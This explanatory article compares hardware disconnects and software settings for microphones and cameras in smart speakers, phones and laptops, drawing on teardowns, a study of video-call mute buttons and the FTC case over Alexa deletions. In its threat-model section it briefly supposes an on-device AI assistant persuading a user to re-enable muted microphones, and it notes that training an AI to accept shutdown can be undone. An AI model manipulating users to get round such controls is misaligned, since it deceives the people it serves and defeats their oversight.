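# Hardware controls and software promises in AI devices and AI chips

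## What a control must guarantee, and against whom

AI devices, such as smart speakers, phones, camera glasses and wearable pins, are consumer products that sense their surroundings and pass the data to an AI system. Their makers supply controls meant to limit this sensing. Some are software settings, which work only if a program enforces them, so anyone who can change the program can change the control. Others are physical disconnects, which cut power, clock or data to a component through circuitry that no software can override. Companies often sell these as "kill switches". AI chips in data centres present a similar choice, but there the control has to stop a computation rather than a microphone. The controls also matter commercially. Privacy fears could slow the adoption of AI devices, according to Reuters' *From smart glasses to AI pins* (2026).

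### From the button to the microphone

When a person presses the mute button on a smart speaker, a red light comes on. For the microphone to be off, the press must also close an electrical contact, and some component must detect this and change the state of a line that the microphone needs. That line may carry the microphone's power, its data or its clock signal (the steady pulse that times its output). The microphone then stops producing output, or its output reaches nothing. The route from a person's action to its effect is called the control path. The red light is on its own branch of this path, which may or may not share wiring with the rest.

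A control path can cross several layers. Apps, including the voice assistant, are at the top. Below them is the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls each app's access to the microphone. Next is firmware, the software stored in or loaded onto a single component such as an audio processor or a camera controller. Below that is the chip, meaning here the logic fixed in silicon at the factory, which limits what firmware can do. The wiring is at the bottom. Each layer can overrule those above it. The kernel can keep sending audio to another program after an app is muted, and an app with the kernel's permission to record still can't do so if no current reaches the microphone. A voice device from Home Assistant, an open-source home automation project, has a mute switch on the case and a mute toggle in its software. The software toggle stops working when the case switch is set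 to mute.

But an update delivered through the operating system may replace the firmware beneath it, and malware in the kernel can sometimes do the same. A low layer therefore gives a strong guarantee only if the layers above cannot alter it. Apple's *Hardware microphone disconnect* describes a cutoff designed to hold against software with kernel privileges and against any firmware in the machine. When someone closes the lid of a current Mac laptop, a sensor signals a small block of logic that cannot be reprogrammed. Within half a second, that logic disables either the microphone's data lines or an input the microphone needs to run, such as the clock. If the lid sensor needs calibration, the factory sets the values and locks them permanently, presumably because an attacker who could change them could make a closed lid register as open.

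"Hardware" and "software" are thus the ends of a range, and users cannot reliably tell where a control falls on it by how a button feels, because a physical button may only send a request to a program. *The Smart² Speaker Blocker* (2019), which presents an open-source privacy filter for smart speakers, distinguishes a hardware mute, which stops the microphone's electrical signal from reaching the device, from a software mute, where the signal arrives and the software ignores it. Owners of many speakers at that time had no clear way to tell which kind of mute they had. A button that springs back after each press also needs something inside the device to store its state, whereas a sliding switch stays in position.

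Amazon now separates the two kinds of "off" in its rules for other companies that build its Alexa assistant into their products. *AVS UX for Product Buttons* requires a hardware control that removes power from all microphones and cameras. It also allows a control called Hands Free, which may be a button on a screen. Turning Hands Free off only stops Alexa from detecting its wake word, the spoken name that begins a request. Someone who calls out to Alexa gets no answer in either state, but with Hands Free off the microphones can still be live for other uses.

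Even control over a device's mains power can fall somewhere between a hardware control and a software promise. *PowerCut and Obfuscator* (2018) explored using a smart plug to cut a speaker's power. The speaker's software cannot prevent this, but the plug also runs software, so the user shifts some trust from the speaker's manufacturer to the plug's.

### Five adversaries

How low in the system a control must operate depends on who might try to defeat it. A misbehaving app is the weakest opponent because it runs at the top layer, where the kernel can deny it access to the microphone, so a software setting may well be enough to stop it. AppleInsider's *iPhone camera microphone dot can be suppressed if you're already hacked* reports that ordinary iPhone apps cannot hide the coloured dots that appear while the camera or microphone is in use.

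Remote malware with kernel privileges is much harder to contain because it runs in the layer that enforces the setting. Researchers at the security company Jamf found that Predator spyware with this access can keep those same dots from appearing. Such an attacker does not need to touch the device. *BlackHat USA 2024* (2024), a statement from the security consultancy NCC Group, describes a Wi-Fi attack on the Sonos One speaker that could have allowed covert recording of all the sound around it. Sonos has since patched the flaws.

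A device's maker can change how the device behaves without breaking in, because it writes the updates. *Physically-intuitive Privacy and Security* (Do, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that many people regard manufacturers and app developers as "honest but curious", meaning that they keep to the law and normal business practice but still have strong incentives to collect data. Makers can announce important changes openly. Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy* tells customers that joining Alexa+, a version of its assistant, turns on Follow Up Mode for compatible Echo speakers, which lets people make further requests without repeating the wake word. Users can see when the mode is active, but signing up for Alexa+ has, as a side effect, changed a setting that governs when audio leaves the house.

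A person holding the device can open the case, cover a light or cut a wire. Do and colleagues exclude anyone with physical access from their threat model (the set of attackers that a design must withstand). This exclusion seems reasonable for a kitchen speaker whose owner is also the person at risk. It does not suit camera glasses, where the wearer has the controls and the people in front of the lens bear the risk, or a laptop that a traveller leaves in a hotel room.

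The remaining adversary is an AI system running on the device. Such a system may need no exploit if its designers have let it change settings for the user, which is much of what makes an assistant useful. It can affect the lower layers only as far as the privileges it holds or can obtain allow, and a cut in the wiring stops it like any other program. Amazon's *Alexa Privacy and Data Handling Overview* (2018) states that neither software nor a voice command can turn an Echo's muted microphones back on. If that is correct, the assistant cannot do so either. But an assistant with a screen or a loudspeaker could give the user a plausible reason to press the button again. The microphones would then turn back on even though the control had worked as designed.

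### Three properties

Three properties of a control must be established separately: it works, nobody can change it later, and someone other than the maker can check it. For example, a mute button that cuts the current to the microphone today may not do so after the next update, and people outside the company may have no way to find out.

Decades ago, security engineers drew up a similar list for the part of a computer that decides which programs may use which data. NIST's *Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems* (2022), a handbook from the US standards agency, requires protective mechanisms to be impossible to bypass, always invoked, tamper-proof and possible to evaluate. The handbook draws on a 1972 report by James P. Anderson.

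A control works only if it is always invoked and cannot be bypassed, which is more demanding than it looks. For televisions with a microphone array in the set and another microphone in the remote control, Amazon's button rules require a switch on the set that cuts power to the array but leaves the remote's microphone working. Amazon's *Turn Your Echo Device's Microphones On or Off* notes that a muted Echo still recognises commands spoken through the Alexa app or the voice remote. The gap is narrow, because a remote typically waits for a person to hold down a button, but the switch does not turn off every microphone in the room.

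Tamper-proofing corresponds to the second property. NIST defines it as protection against unauthorised modification. That wording fits malware better than it fits the maker, whose updates are authorised by definition. A user who worries about the maker needs a control that even an official update cannot change.

An evaluatable mechanism must be small and simple enough for analysis and testing to give adequate confidence in it. Otherwise, Anderson argued, there is "no basis for certifying a system as secure". A handful of fixed logic gates should meet this requirement far more easily than an operating system because there is much less to examine, and this may be the best argument for hardware controls. Circuits can still have faults, and makers can misdescribe them.

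NIST's criterion does not specify who should do the examining. When the maker is one of the adversaries, its own assurance is not enough. Hackaday's *Is Your Echo Flex Listening* (2021) describes an outsider who opened an Amazon speaker and stripped the packaging from a chip to learn whether the mute button works. Such a check is useful, but few owners could repeat it, and it covers only the device examined, as it was at the time.

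Andrew Huang, a hardware engineer, and Edward Snowden, the former US intelligence contractor, tried to make checking routine. They designed a module that attaches to an iPhone and monitors the signals controlling its radios. According to Bunnie Studios' *Countering Lawful Abuses of Digital Surveillance*, the module does not rely on the phone's operating system being trustworthy. Schneier (2017), in *A Hardware Privacy Monitor for iPhones*, reproduces their design goals. Users should be able to inspect the whole module and verify it in the field. Its processing should be separate from the phone's, and it should resist deception even by a firmware update signed by the phone's maker. A working prototype existed by 2017.

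### Off, and reported as off

Huang and Snowden called a phone's airplane mode a "soft switch" and warned that "the graphics on the screen have no essential correlation with the hardware state" (quoted in MacRumors, 2016). An owner who sees the aeroplane icon infers that the radios are silent, but on iPhones of that period GPS stayed active in airplane mode. Malware could also activate the radios without any sign in the interface, as they explained in a passage quoted in The Intercept's *Edward Snowden's New Research Aims to Keep Smartphones From Betraying Their Owners* (2016). The screen shows only what the device reports, so a user cannot tell from it whether a sensor is actually off.

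The red light on the speaker raises the same difficulty unless the wiring ties it to the microphones. Amazon said in 2018 that power can reach the light or the microphones, but never both. That would make the circuit an interlock, meaning wiring that makes one state impossible without another. A lit light would then mean that the microphones are off, but little could be inferred from a dark one, since the light itself may have failed. Amazon's Echo Show and Echo Spot also displayed a red bar or ring on the screen when muted. Software draws the bar or ring, while the circuit controls the light if Amazon's description is right, but both look like red marks to someone across the room.

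NIST's handbook ranks ways of dealing with a hazard, with designing it out first and alerting people well down the order. It cautions that an alert has no value if people cannot respond appropriately. By that ranking, the protection comes from the disconnect, which the light alerts people to.

### Beyond the sensor

Mute buttons, unplugging and lid sensors all affect data collection. Do and colleagues point out that transfer, storage and processing also affect privacy, and that these typically happen in back-end systems users cannot reach. Muting a device does not affect earlier requests. According to Amazon's current privacy answers, if a customer chooses not to save voice recordings, the company keeps the text transcripts for 30 days after the last interaction in a chat, unless the customer deletes them sooner. Amazon also says that people review what it calls an extremely small sample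 of interactions to help train its models, and that it may keep using systems it trained on a customer's data after the customer deletes that data.

These are commitments about a company's conduct, which law, contracts and audits can help enforce but a circuit cannot. The mute button is therefore not defective for failing to guarantee them. Schneier had a similar reservation about the iPhone module, which does nothing about the location tracking and the records of who talks to whom that come with ordinary phone use.

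### Four questions for any control

A control can be judged by what it stops, who can undo it, who can check it and what the user gives up by using it. The answers differ sharply even among three ways of quieting the same kind of speaker without a battery.

| | Hands Free off, on a screen | Button that cuts microphone power | Pulling the plug |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it stops | Wake-word detection; the microphones may stay live | The device's own microphones, but not those in a remote or a phone | Everything the device does |
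| Who can undo it | The user, the maker by update, malware with enough privileges | Whoever presses the button, if the circuit is as the maker describes | Whoever plugs it back in |
| Who can check it | Mainly the maker | Someone able to open the device and trace the circuit | Anyone who can see the plug |
| What it costs in use | Little; a button press still starts a request | No hands-free requests until someone presses the button again | A trip to the socket, no functions at all, then a wait for the restart |

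Unplugging a device does best on the first three questions and worst on the last. Some people accept the inconvenience. A smart-speaker owner in Saudi Arabia told the interviewers for *Unplug, Mute, Avoid* (2025) about unplugging the device to make sure it would not work. But inconvenience also weakens protection, because a control does nothing when people don't use it. Most people who cover their webcams by hand admit to forgetting to put the cover back, according to Do and colleagues.

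## How software settings fail, and what they do better

A software setting can fail without anyone breaking into the device. It may do less than its label suggests from the day it ships, its maker may withdraw it, or the company may break the promise behind it on servers that customers cannot see. A device may also look switched off while parts of it are still running. Each of these failures has been documented in a widely used product.

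### A mute button inside the app

When someone turns off the camera in a video call on Windows or macOS, the operating system generally stops the app from receiving pictures. It usually doesn't block sound when they press mute. Each app provides its own mute button, so the app may still receive sound from the microphone. In *Are You Really Muted?*, Yang, West and colleagues (2022) investigated what ten apps did with that sound, counting Microsoft's Teams and Skype as one.

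The researchers first surveyed 223 people who had worked from home during the pandemic. Respondents split almost evenly on whether a muted app has access to the microphone, but 173 thought it should have access only when the user is in a meeting and unmuted. The researchers then joined meetings on Windows, macOS and Linux and recorded when audio passed from the operating system to each app, with mute on and off. For web apps, they did the same inside Chromium, an open-source browser.

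In the browser, pressing mute cut off the audio before it reached the app. Most apps installed directly on Windows or macOS kept the microphone open but checked only status signals, such as whether the microphone was picking up silence. Zoom can use such a signal to warn people who start talking while muted. The researchers found no sign that these apps read the sound itself, but Cisco's Webex read raw audio continuously, whether or not the user had pressed mute. The researchers couldn't determine what Teams and Skype did, because both bypass the standard Windows interface they were monitoring.

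Reading sound on the user's own computer is less worrying than sending it elsewhere, so the team checked what Webex sent over the network. Once a minute, the muted app sent Cisco the maximum, average and minimum audio gain, which is how much the software amplifies the microphone's signal. These figures track how loud the room is. To test whether they could reveal what a user was doing, the researchers played YouTube recordings of six activities, including typing, vacuum cleaning and dogs barking, near computers with Webex muted. A classifier trained on the gain figures identified the activity with about 82% accuracy, against roughly 17% for guessing. The conditions were favourable, with one room and one activity at a time, and the classifier often confused cooking with typing. Even so, Cisco's privacy data sheet said that Webex did not "monitor or interfere with your meeting traffic or content".

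Abhay Kulkarni gave Cisco's explanation in *Innovation Behind Webex Mute*. Webex sampled the microphone to tell people when they were speaking while muted, a feature it had introduced in November 2020. It analyzed the audio on the user's computer and never sent the audio itself to the cloud. The gain figures helped Cisco keep volume consistent and troubleshoot meetings. After hearing from the researchers, Cisco sent zeros instead of the figures whenever a user was muted. Webex presumably still samples the microphone locally, because the warning to muted speakers depends on it.

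Kassem Fawaz, one of the study's researchers, told the University of Wisconsin-Madison that in the vast majority of cases the apps "do not give up access to the microphone" on mute, but the tracing found only Webex continuously reading the sound. Yang and colleagues propose a mute that the operating system enforces, with a microphone indicator that turns off when the user mutes. This would stop a misbehaving app from listening, but not malware in the kernel. A maker could go further and put the mute in an isolated processor environment, a small separate software system on the chip that the main operating system cannot alter.

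### An option withdrawn by email

In an interview for Data Privacy Day, Amazon staff announced "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", a setting that would let some Echo speakers in the US process the audio of requests on the device instead of in the cloud. Engineers had shrunk speech-recognition models of many gigabytes to fit on a single speaker. In March 2025, Amazon emailed customers who had turned the setting on that it would end on 28 March. The email appears in Boing Boing's *No more opting out of Alexa getting your voice recordings for AI* (2025). Amazon said it was ending the setting because it was expanding generative AI features that run in its cloud.

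Amazon's removal of the option affected few people. It worked on only three models, for US customers with devices set to English, and Amazon said under 0.03% of customers used it, according to SecurityWeek's *Amazon Ends Little-Used Privacy Feature That Let Echo Users Opt Out*. With the option on, the speaker still turned requests into text and sent the text to Amazon's cloud, according to TechRadar's *No, Amazon isn't changing how all Echos process your voice requests* and a radio interview with the journalist Jennifer Tuohy on Alabama Public Radio's site (2025). The option's name was accurate, but some customers may have wrongly taken it to mean that their requests stayed at home.

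Boing Boing's headline is misleading in the other direction. The email was about where Amazon processes audio, and Amazon says customers can still choose whether it uses their recordings to improve its services.

Amazon moved the affected customers to another setting, "Don't save recordings". Under the old option, the audio never reached Amazon, so its servers held no recording that an employee could hear or a thief could steal. Now Amazon receives the audio and promises to delete it after processing.

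Amazon had a reasonable case for the change, because almost nobody used the option and, as TechRadar notes, the new assistant may draw on a user's tone of voice, which a transcript loses. But that should not reassure anyone who relies on a setting, since companies have the most reason to drop privacy options that few people use and that interfere with new features. The hardware in the three models was just as capable of local processing on 29 March as two days earlier. If the microphone button cuts power through fixed circuitry, as Amazon says, the company could not remotely remove it from speakers it had already sold. Training an AI model to accept shutdown can be undone in a similar way, because its developer can retrain it.

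### Deleted on the screen

Amazon also told Alexa users that they could delete their voice recordings at any time. According to the US Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023), until mid-2019 the company deleted the audio on request but kept written transcripts and used them to improve its products. When a user selected "delete recording", the play button and the text both disappeared from the screen, so it looked as if Amazon had deleted the transcript too.

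The complaint, which the department filed on behalf of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, also covers location data from the Alexa app. Amazon discovered in February 2018 that it was keeping some data that users had asked it to delete. It wrongly recorded the problem as fixed that October, found in April 2019 that the problem remained, and took corrective action that September. More deletion errors kept coming to light until early 2022. The undeleted data was in secondary storage that deletion requests did not reach, and employees regularly used data from that storage to improve Alexa.

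These are allegations. Amazon disputed the FTC's claims, denied breaking the law, and settled. If the account of the location data is right, Amazon seems more likely to have lost track of its copies than to have planned to deceive customers, though the result for them was much the same. According to the complaint, users also had no way to find out whether Amazon had fully carried out their requests.

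### Switched off, still transmitting

Huang and Snowden's warning about airplane mode concerned phones that were on. The protection from switching a phone off also depends on what the maker means by "off". In *Evil Never Sleeps*, Classen, Heinrich and colleagues (2022) found that some wireless chips in recent iPhones running iOS 15 kept running after the owner shut the phone down. The phone's power-management unit can supply individual chips while the main processor and operating system are off.

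Apple had good reasons for this design. A lost phone can keep sending Bluetooth signals so that its owner can find it, and a digital car key or travel card can still work for up to five hours after the battery runs low. The shutdown screen tells users that the phone remains findable and lets them turn this off. But Apple had not documented how the Bluetooth feature worked, and Classen and colleagues showed that someone able to modify the Bluetooth chip's firmware could run malware on the chip while the phone was off. Their demonstration concerned a radio, so it bears on whether a phone that appears to be off can transmit or reveal its location, but it did not show that such a phone can record a conversation.

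The researchers distinguish this from a fake shutdown, in which malware turns off the screen but leaves the rest of the device running. They report that the US National Security Agency used this method on smart TVs. Unusual battery drain might reveal a fake shutdown on a phone, but a single low-power chip running is much harder to notice. They consider the risk relevant to journalists and other high-value targets.

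The same feature could also mislead owners who wanted the phone to keep transmitting. After an ordinary shutdown, the phone sent its signals for at most 24 hours, and in many tests it sent none. The shutdown screen did not mention a time limit, so an owner might still expect to find a lost phone days later.

### Repair, permission and records

A company can repair software after selling it. Cisco says it heard from the researchers studying mute buttons in January 2022 and removed the gain figures in that month's Webex release, though Yang and colleagues described the work as still under way in February. Either way, customers did not need to buy anything or open a device. By contrast, the iPhones' low-power support is part of the hardware, and Classen and colleagues point out that software changes cannot remove it. Building a function into hardware makes a mistake as hard to remove as a protection.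 The drawback of software is that the same update process that repaired Webex can also remove a setting, as it did on the Echo.

Software is also more selective. Windows and macOS ask the user to approve microphone access separately for each app, and a browser can mute one meeting while a dictation program keeps working. A switch that cuts the microphone's power stops both. It would also stop the warning people get when they talk while muted, which some users may value more than the extra assurance. Other software controls apply for a limited time or purpose. Consumer Reports' *How to Set Up a Smart Speaker for Privacy* describes Google's Guest Mode, in which a speaker still answers requests but Google keeps neither the recordings nor a record of what the guest asked for. A microphone switch cannot do this, because the microphone has to be on to hear the request and the restriction applies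 to what happens afterwards.

Software can also keep records of access. Windows logs when each app opens and closes a connection to the microphone, and the Alexa app lists which skills (add-ons, often from other companies) have asked for access to a customer's data and which have received it. A plain sliding switch keeps no history, so its owner cannot tell whether someone turned the microphone on for an hour last week. But the Windows log does not show whether an app read any sound, which is why the mute study needed special tools. Malware with enough privileges may be able to alter a log, and a company's own display may be incomplete, as allegedly happened with the disappearing Alexa transcripts.

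Outsiders can inspect software if its maker lets them. Because Chromium's source code is public, Yang and colleagues could add their own logging and watch the audio stop when someone pressed mute. They call it straightforward to check that a browser-based app mutes correctly, but they could not establish what happened to the sound in Teams and Skype. Public code is weaker evidence if nobody can connect it to the program on the device. Some projects therefore use reproducible builds, publishing enough detail for outsiders to compile the code themselves and check that the result is identical to the file users receive. One such check covers every copy of that file, whereas opening up a speaker tells an inspector only about that speaker. The build check does not cover what happens on a company's servers.

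### Promises with a penalty attached

The law gives a company a reason to keep its word when outsiders cannot check. The US Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices, so a company can be held to account if a statement such as "you can delete your recordings" is false. Amazon's settlement took effect as a court order in July 2023. According to the US Department of Justice's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty*, the order bars Amazon from misrepresenting how it keeps and deletes voice and location data and requires it to delete such data on request. The FTC adds that Amazon may not create or improve any data product using data that customers have asked it to delete.

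The court order probably matters more than the penalty. The complaint puts Amazon's annual revenue above $380 billion, so the penalty equals about 35 minutes of sales. If Amazon broke a promise about deletion, it would now also breach the order, and other companies can see what the regulator expects. The FTC advises businesses to delete files from backups and separate databases too.

Enforcement can also influence a company before a case reaches court. Amazon introduced automatic deletion of recordings in September 2019, two months after the FTC's first formal demand for information. The demand may have prompted the change, but the timing alone does not prove it.

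Even so, enforcement was slow. Amazon allegedly stopped keeping the transcripts in mid-2019, but the government did not file its complaint until May 2023, after the company had used them to improve its products. A penalty also cannot make a recording private again once an employee has heard it. The government alleged that 30,000 employees had access to Alexa recordings for about a year and that roughly half of them had no business need for it.

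Private lawsuits face a further obstacle because the people suing must show that the broken promise harmed them. In a Seattle case brought by Alexa users, the judge assumed for the sake of argument that Amazon had broken its promise to delete audio on request. The judge still rejected the users' consumer-protection claim over deletion because none of them said they had tried to delete anything (US District Court for the Western District of Washington, *Order Granting in Part Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2026). However, Top Class Actions (2026) reports that a federal judge in Illinois has allowed about 1.2 million Alexa users to sue as a group over the collection of their voice data.

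In the Seattle case, the plaintiffs complained that Echo devices sometimes start recording after mishearing the wake word, on average one to three times per device per month. The court found no deception, because Amazon had told customers that this could happen. Liability for deception holds a company to what it disclosed, which may be less than its customers assumed. Amazon's current privacy answers disclose, for example, that a deletion request may not remove copies that the company has stripped of identifying details. Amazon also gave notice before it ended "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", so a deception claim over that change would probably have been hard to win.

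## Physical disconnects for microphones and cameras

Most controls on microphones and cameras follow one of four designs. The weakest is a button that sends a request to software. A stronger design is a button that flips a latch, a one-bit memory circuit that controls the sensor's power. A switch in the power or data line is stronger still, and a barrier or gap that the user can see is the strongest.

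### From a request to a gap

The button on top of the Sonos One, a speaker with Alexa built in, sends a request to mute the microphones. In a thread on the company's forum, *Sonos app can turn a disabled Sonos One microphone back on*, an owner described muting one speaker of a stereo pair with this button. When the owner later turned Alexa off and on again in the app, the muted speaker's microphone came back on. A Sonos employee explained that a speaker turns on its microphone when someone first authorises it with an Alexa account, "even if you've turned it off previously". The employee also confirmed that the button does not cut the circuit, though the light on the speaker shares the microphones' power.

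Nothing malicious happened here, and most people who enable a voice assistant presumably want a live microphone. But anyone who controls the speaker's software can turn on the microphone the same way. The Wi-Fi attack NCC Group described was on this model.

A latch can let a button control the microphones' power without software. The Echo speakers discussed below contain a common type, the D flip-flop, which has a data input, a clock input and two outputs that always have opposite values. When the signal at the clock input rises, the flip-flop copies the value at its data input to its main output and holds it there. If a designer connects the opposite output to the data input and the button to the clock input, each press reverses the stored bit, which can turn a transistor in the microphones' power supply on or off. Software plays no role in this switching as long as no wire from the processor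 can change the stored bit.

A sliding switch in the power line needs no latch. Home Assistant's *The era of open voice assistants has arrived* (2024) advertises a $59 device with a mute switch of this kind, which "physically cuts power to the microphone". Several people in the Sonos thread wanted the same thing, and the company's later Era 100 speaker has a switch on the back that disconnects all power to the microphone hardware, according to the repair site iFixit. A separate button on top turns off voice services but leaves the microphones available for other features. The presence of a slider is little evidence that the power is cut, because a maker can just as easily wire one to a processor's input.

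For cameras, a piece of tape is better than any of these. Do and colleagues point out that people already understand how an opaque object blocks a line of sight. They can check the tape at a glance, and no remote attacker can remove it. Sound is harder to block because it travels through walls and closed doors. Radio signals can also get past a barrier. Some people keep contactless cards in metal-lined wallets to stop strangers from scanning them, but research that Do and colleagues cite found that metal sleeves may not fully block the signals. A visible barrier is therefore most trustworthy when people understand well what it blocks, as they do with light.

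The equivalent for a microphone is a visible gap in its power connection. Candid Mic, a prototype from the same researchers, lets users see whether the microphone is connected. A maker can also leave the microphone out. Sonos sells the Era 100 SL, which lacks the standard model's microphones, according to SoundGuys' *Sonos launches new Play portable speaker, introduces mic-free Era 100 SL*. Owners willing to open the case can remove the microphones from existing devices. A writer at the blog Southern Fried Science removed all seven from an Amazon Echo, and the speaker otherwise kept working but could no longer pick up sound.

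### Inside the Echo Flex

Amazon's Echo Flex is a small speaker that plugs into a wall socket. It has two microphones and a mute button that glows red. The hardware blog Electronupdate took an Echo Flex apart to find out whether the button does what Amazon says. Wearable Reviews' *Is the Amazon Echo Flex mute button real or fake?* summarises the investigation. Electronupdate traced the signal from the button to a chip marked "ICFJ". A chip marked "VC74" was next to it, and a microphone was beyond that.

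Markings on chips this small are hard to interpret, and someone who distrusts the maker has no reason to believe them. Electronupdate therefore removed the packaging and examined the silicon. According to Hackaday, the parts were a Schmitt trigger, a flip-flop and a NAND gate.

All three are simple. When someone presses a button, its metal contacts usually bounce, touching and separating several times within a few thousandths of a second. A flip-flop could treat each bounce as another press. A Schmitt trigger switches on at one voltage and off at a lower one, so small wobbles between the two have no effect. With a little smoothing, the flip-flop gets one clean signal per press and stores whether the speaker is muted.

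A NAND gate takes two signals, and its output is low only when both are high. In a mute circuit, a designer could use one to make the microphones run only when the latch and the processor both allow it. Software could then mute the microphones but couldn't turn them on while the latch had them muted. A NAND gate can also reverse a signal or drive a light.

Electronupdate drew a simplified circuit diagram from these parts and concluded that the microphones have no power when the button glows red. This is much better evidence than Amazon's description, because it comes from an outsider who did not rely on labels. None of the three chips runs a program, so they contain no firmware that an update could replace.

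The teardown leaves some doubt. A 74-type flip-flop normally has extra pins that force its output high or low regardless of the button. If a wire connected one of those pins to the processor, software might be able to unmute the speaker, and the button would still behave normally when tested. Ruling this out requires tracing every pin. The Flex shows no sign of such a wire, and Hackaday judged that the button appears to be real.

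### Conflicting accounts of the Echo Dot

The evidence is less clear for the Echo Dot, a more popular speaker. Hackaday's *Taking A Peek Inside Amazon's Latest Dot* (2019) covered the third-generation model and reported a flip-flop that seemed intended to cut the audio. One reader asked why this would prevent someone from turning the microphone back on remotely, and another noted that the article had not really traced the circuit.

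*Echo Dot 3rd Gen Digging Deeper* (2019) investigated further with a multimeter, an oscilloscope and 89 test points on the upper circuit board. Applying a high voltage to one of the flip-flop's clock inputs turned on the red ring, so the latch plays some part in muting. But the investigators could not find how it silenced the microphones. The Dot's four microphones feed two chips that convert their signals to digital data, and neither has a pin for switching it off. The post concludes that the mute is "most likely software based", in which case someone could record while the owner believes the microphones are off.

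That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because Amazon says the button removes power from the microphones, which come before the converters in the chain. An unpowered microphone would give a converter nothing useful to convert, whether or not the converter had an off pin. The investigators did not find a cut, but they did not report tracing the microphones' supply line and finding it intact. Measuring the voltage at a microphone's power pin with the red ring lit would probably show whether the button cuts the power. The Flex result makes a real disconnect in the Dot more likely, since both speakers have a similar flip-flop, but Amazon could have wired the two differently.

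Sources also disagree about the second-generation Dot. Bild, in *Listen Up (+Down)*, describes its built-in mute as software but doesn't report a test. Amazon says in its 2018 privacy overview, which covers this model, that the button electrically disconnects the microphones. iFixit's parts list for an earlier Dot includes a pair of flip-flops and a Schmitt trigger, much like the parts in the Flex. Engineers use such chips for many purposes, so the list is weak evidence at best.

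Bild's article describes how Andrew Peters, a hobbyist, added a mute to the Dot. The speaker's seven microphones share a single data line to the processor. Peters fitted a small microcontroller board inside the case and connected it to that line. When someone presses both volume buttons at once, the board holds the line at a low voltage, so no microphone data can reach the processor. Bild calls this a hardware mute, but a program on the added board controls when the line is blocked, so the user relies on Peters's code instead of Amazon's. That may be better, because Peters's program is tiny and Amazon's updates do not change it.

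### What a latch does after a power cut

Bild also reports that if the power flickers, a muted Dot restarts with its microphones on, and the owner may not notice. But Amazon said in its 2018 overview that an Echo muted before it lost power will still be muted when the power returns. Amazon may have changed the behaviour between versions, a brief flicker may have a different effect from pulling the plug, or one of the two accounts may be wrong.

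The chips alone cannot do what Amazon describes, because a latch stores its bit only while it has power. Texas Instruments' *SN74LV574A* (1998), a data sheet for a chip containing flip-flops, states, "There is no default state for each latch at start-up." In an application note for the same company, Land and Xu (2015) explain that the state after power-up depends on voltage thresholds inside the chip, which vary with temperature, supply voltage and manufacturing batch. A speaker that relied on a latch alone might not always restart in the same mute state.

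To avoid this, Land and Xu recommend using the clear and preset pins, which force a known state as the power comes up, and delaying the first clock signal until the supply voltage is steady. The designer then has to choose the state. If the speaker always starts muted, it fails safely, but after every power cut it does not respond until someone presses the button. If it always starts unmuted, it works again without a button press, but a power cut could turn on a microphone that someone had switched off. A reader of Hackaday's article on the Flex thought that the Flex's circuit defaults to unmuted and suggested rewiring it to the flip-flop's opposite output so that it would start muted.

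To restore the state the owner last chose, as Amazon says it does, the Echo needs memory that survives without power. The obvious candidate is the flash memory that holds its software. A program could read the saved setting at start-up and mute the microphones again. This would be consistent with Amazon's statement that software cannot turn muted microphones back on, because the program would only need to be able to mute them. But keeping the microphones muted after a restart would then depend partly on software. A fault or an attacker could stop the program from restoring the mute, and the microphones might be live for a few seconds before it ran. Amazon may instead use a separate component to store the state.

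Malware might unmute the speaker if the processor can switch off the latch's power or drive its clear pin. An ordinary software restart does not necessarily unmute it, because the latch may keep its power while the processor reboots. Owners can test whether losing power unmutes a speaker by muting it, unplugging it, plugging it back in and seeing whether it responds to its wake word. Checking whether software can reset the latch requires a circuit diagram or a teardown. A sliding switch in the power line avoids the problem.

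### Closing the lid

On Apple's laptops, closing the lid triggers the disconnect. In Apple's published circuit diagram, a lid sensor with factory-locked calibration feeds a small block of fixed logic. The sensor detects that the lid is closed from a physical property, such as a magnetic field or the hinge angle.

The logic ignores rapid flickers in the sensor's signal and uses slightly different thresholds for opening and closing, so a lid resting near the switching point does not turn the microphone on and off repeatedly. The logic can wait up to 500 milliseconds before acting, so the microphone may briefly pick up sound after the lid closes.

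Depending on the model, the logic then cuts either the microphone's data lines or an input such as its clock. With the data lines disabled, the microphone can keep producing output, but the output can't reach the rest of the device. A digital microphone sends data in step with the clock, so it sends nothing without one. Neither method requires cutting the microphone's power.

The same feature can come with different guarantees on different Apple laptops. Every Apple laptop with the T2 security chip has the disconnect, but Apple says it works through "hardware alone" only on the 13-inch MacBook Pro and MacBook Air with that chip, on all T2 laptops from 2019 or later, and on the newer machines with Apple's own processors. Some larger laptops from before 2019 presumably also relied on firmware, which an attacker could target.

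Apple leaves the camera connected because the closed lid blocks its view, so any picture that software took would be black. The lid doesn't block sound in the same way, so closing it disconnects the microphone. This reasoning applies less well to the iPad. Models from 2020 onwards disconnect the microphone when someone closes a compatible case, but many cases leave the rear camera uncovered.

The lid offers no protection while the laptop is open, which is when most people use it and talk near it. It also gives no sign that the disconnect has happened. An owner could connect an external screen, start a recording, close the lid and check that the sound stops. But macOS could also mute the microphone in software, so this test cannot confirm that the hardware disconnects it. To confirm that, owners have to rely on Apple or on someone who has examined the circuit.

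### Phones and laptops with switches

A few makers sell phones and laptops with switches that disconnect the microphone or camera while the device is in use. Purism's Librem 5, a phone that runs Linux, has three switches on its side: one for the cameras and microphone, one for Wi-Fi and Bluetooth, and one for the cellular modem. Pine64's PinePhone has separate switches for the microphone and for each camera, but they are tiny and sit under the back cover. Framework's laptops have two sliders next to the webcam, one for the camera and one for the microphones.

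These layouts involve a compromise between precision and convenience. A Librem 5 owner can switch off the microphone and camera within a second, but taking a photograph means turning on the microphone as well. A PinePhone owner can keep the microphone off permanently and still take pictures, which suits someone who never makes voice calls, but few people will take the back off a phone before each private conversation. Framework's laptops have room for sliders that are both separate and easy to reach.

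Purism and Pine64 have also published circuit diagrams, so outsiders can trace the wires from a switch without opening a phone. Nabu Casa's *Home Assistant Voice Preview Edition PCB design files* provides the full circuit board design of Home Assistant's voice device as open source. According to the revision notes in the schematic from Home Assistant (2024), the designers connected a signal named "Mute_DET" to a buffer chip. The name suggests that this signal reports the mute switch's position to the rest of the device. If so, anyone worried about software control can use the diagram to check that the connection only carries information out of the switch and cannot restore the microphone's power.

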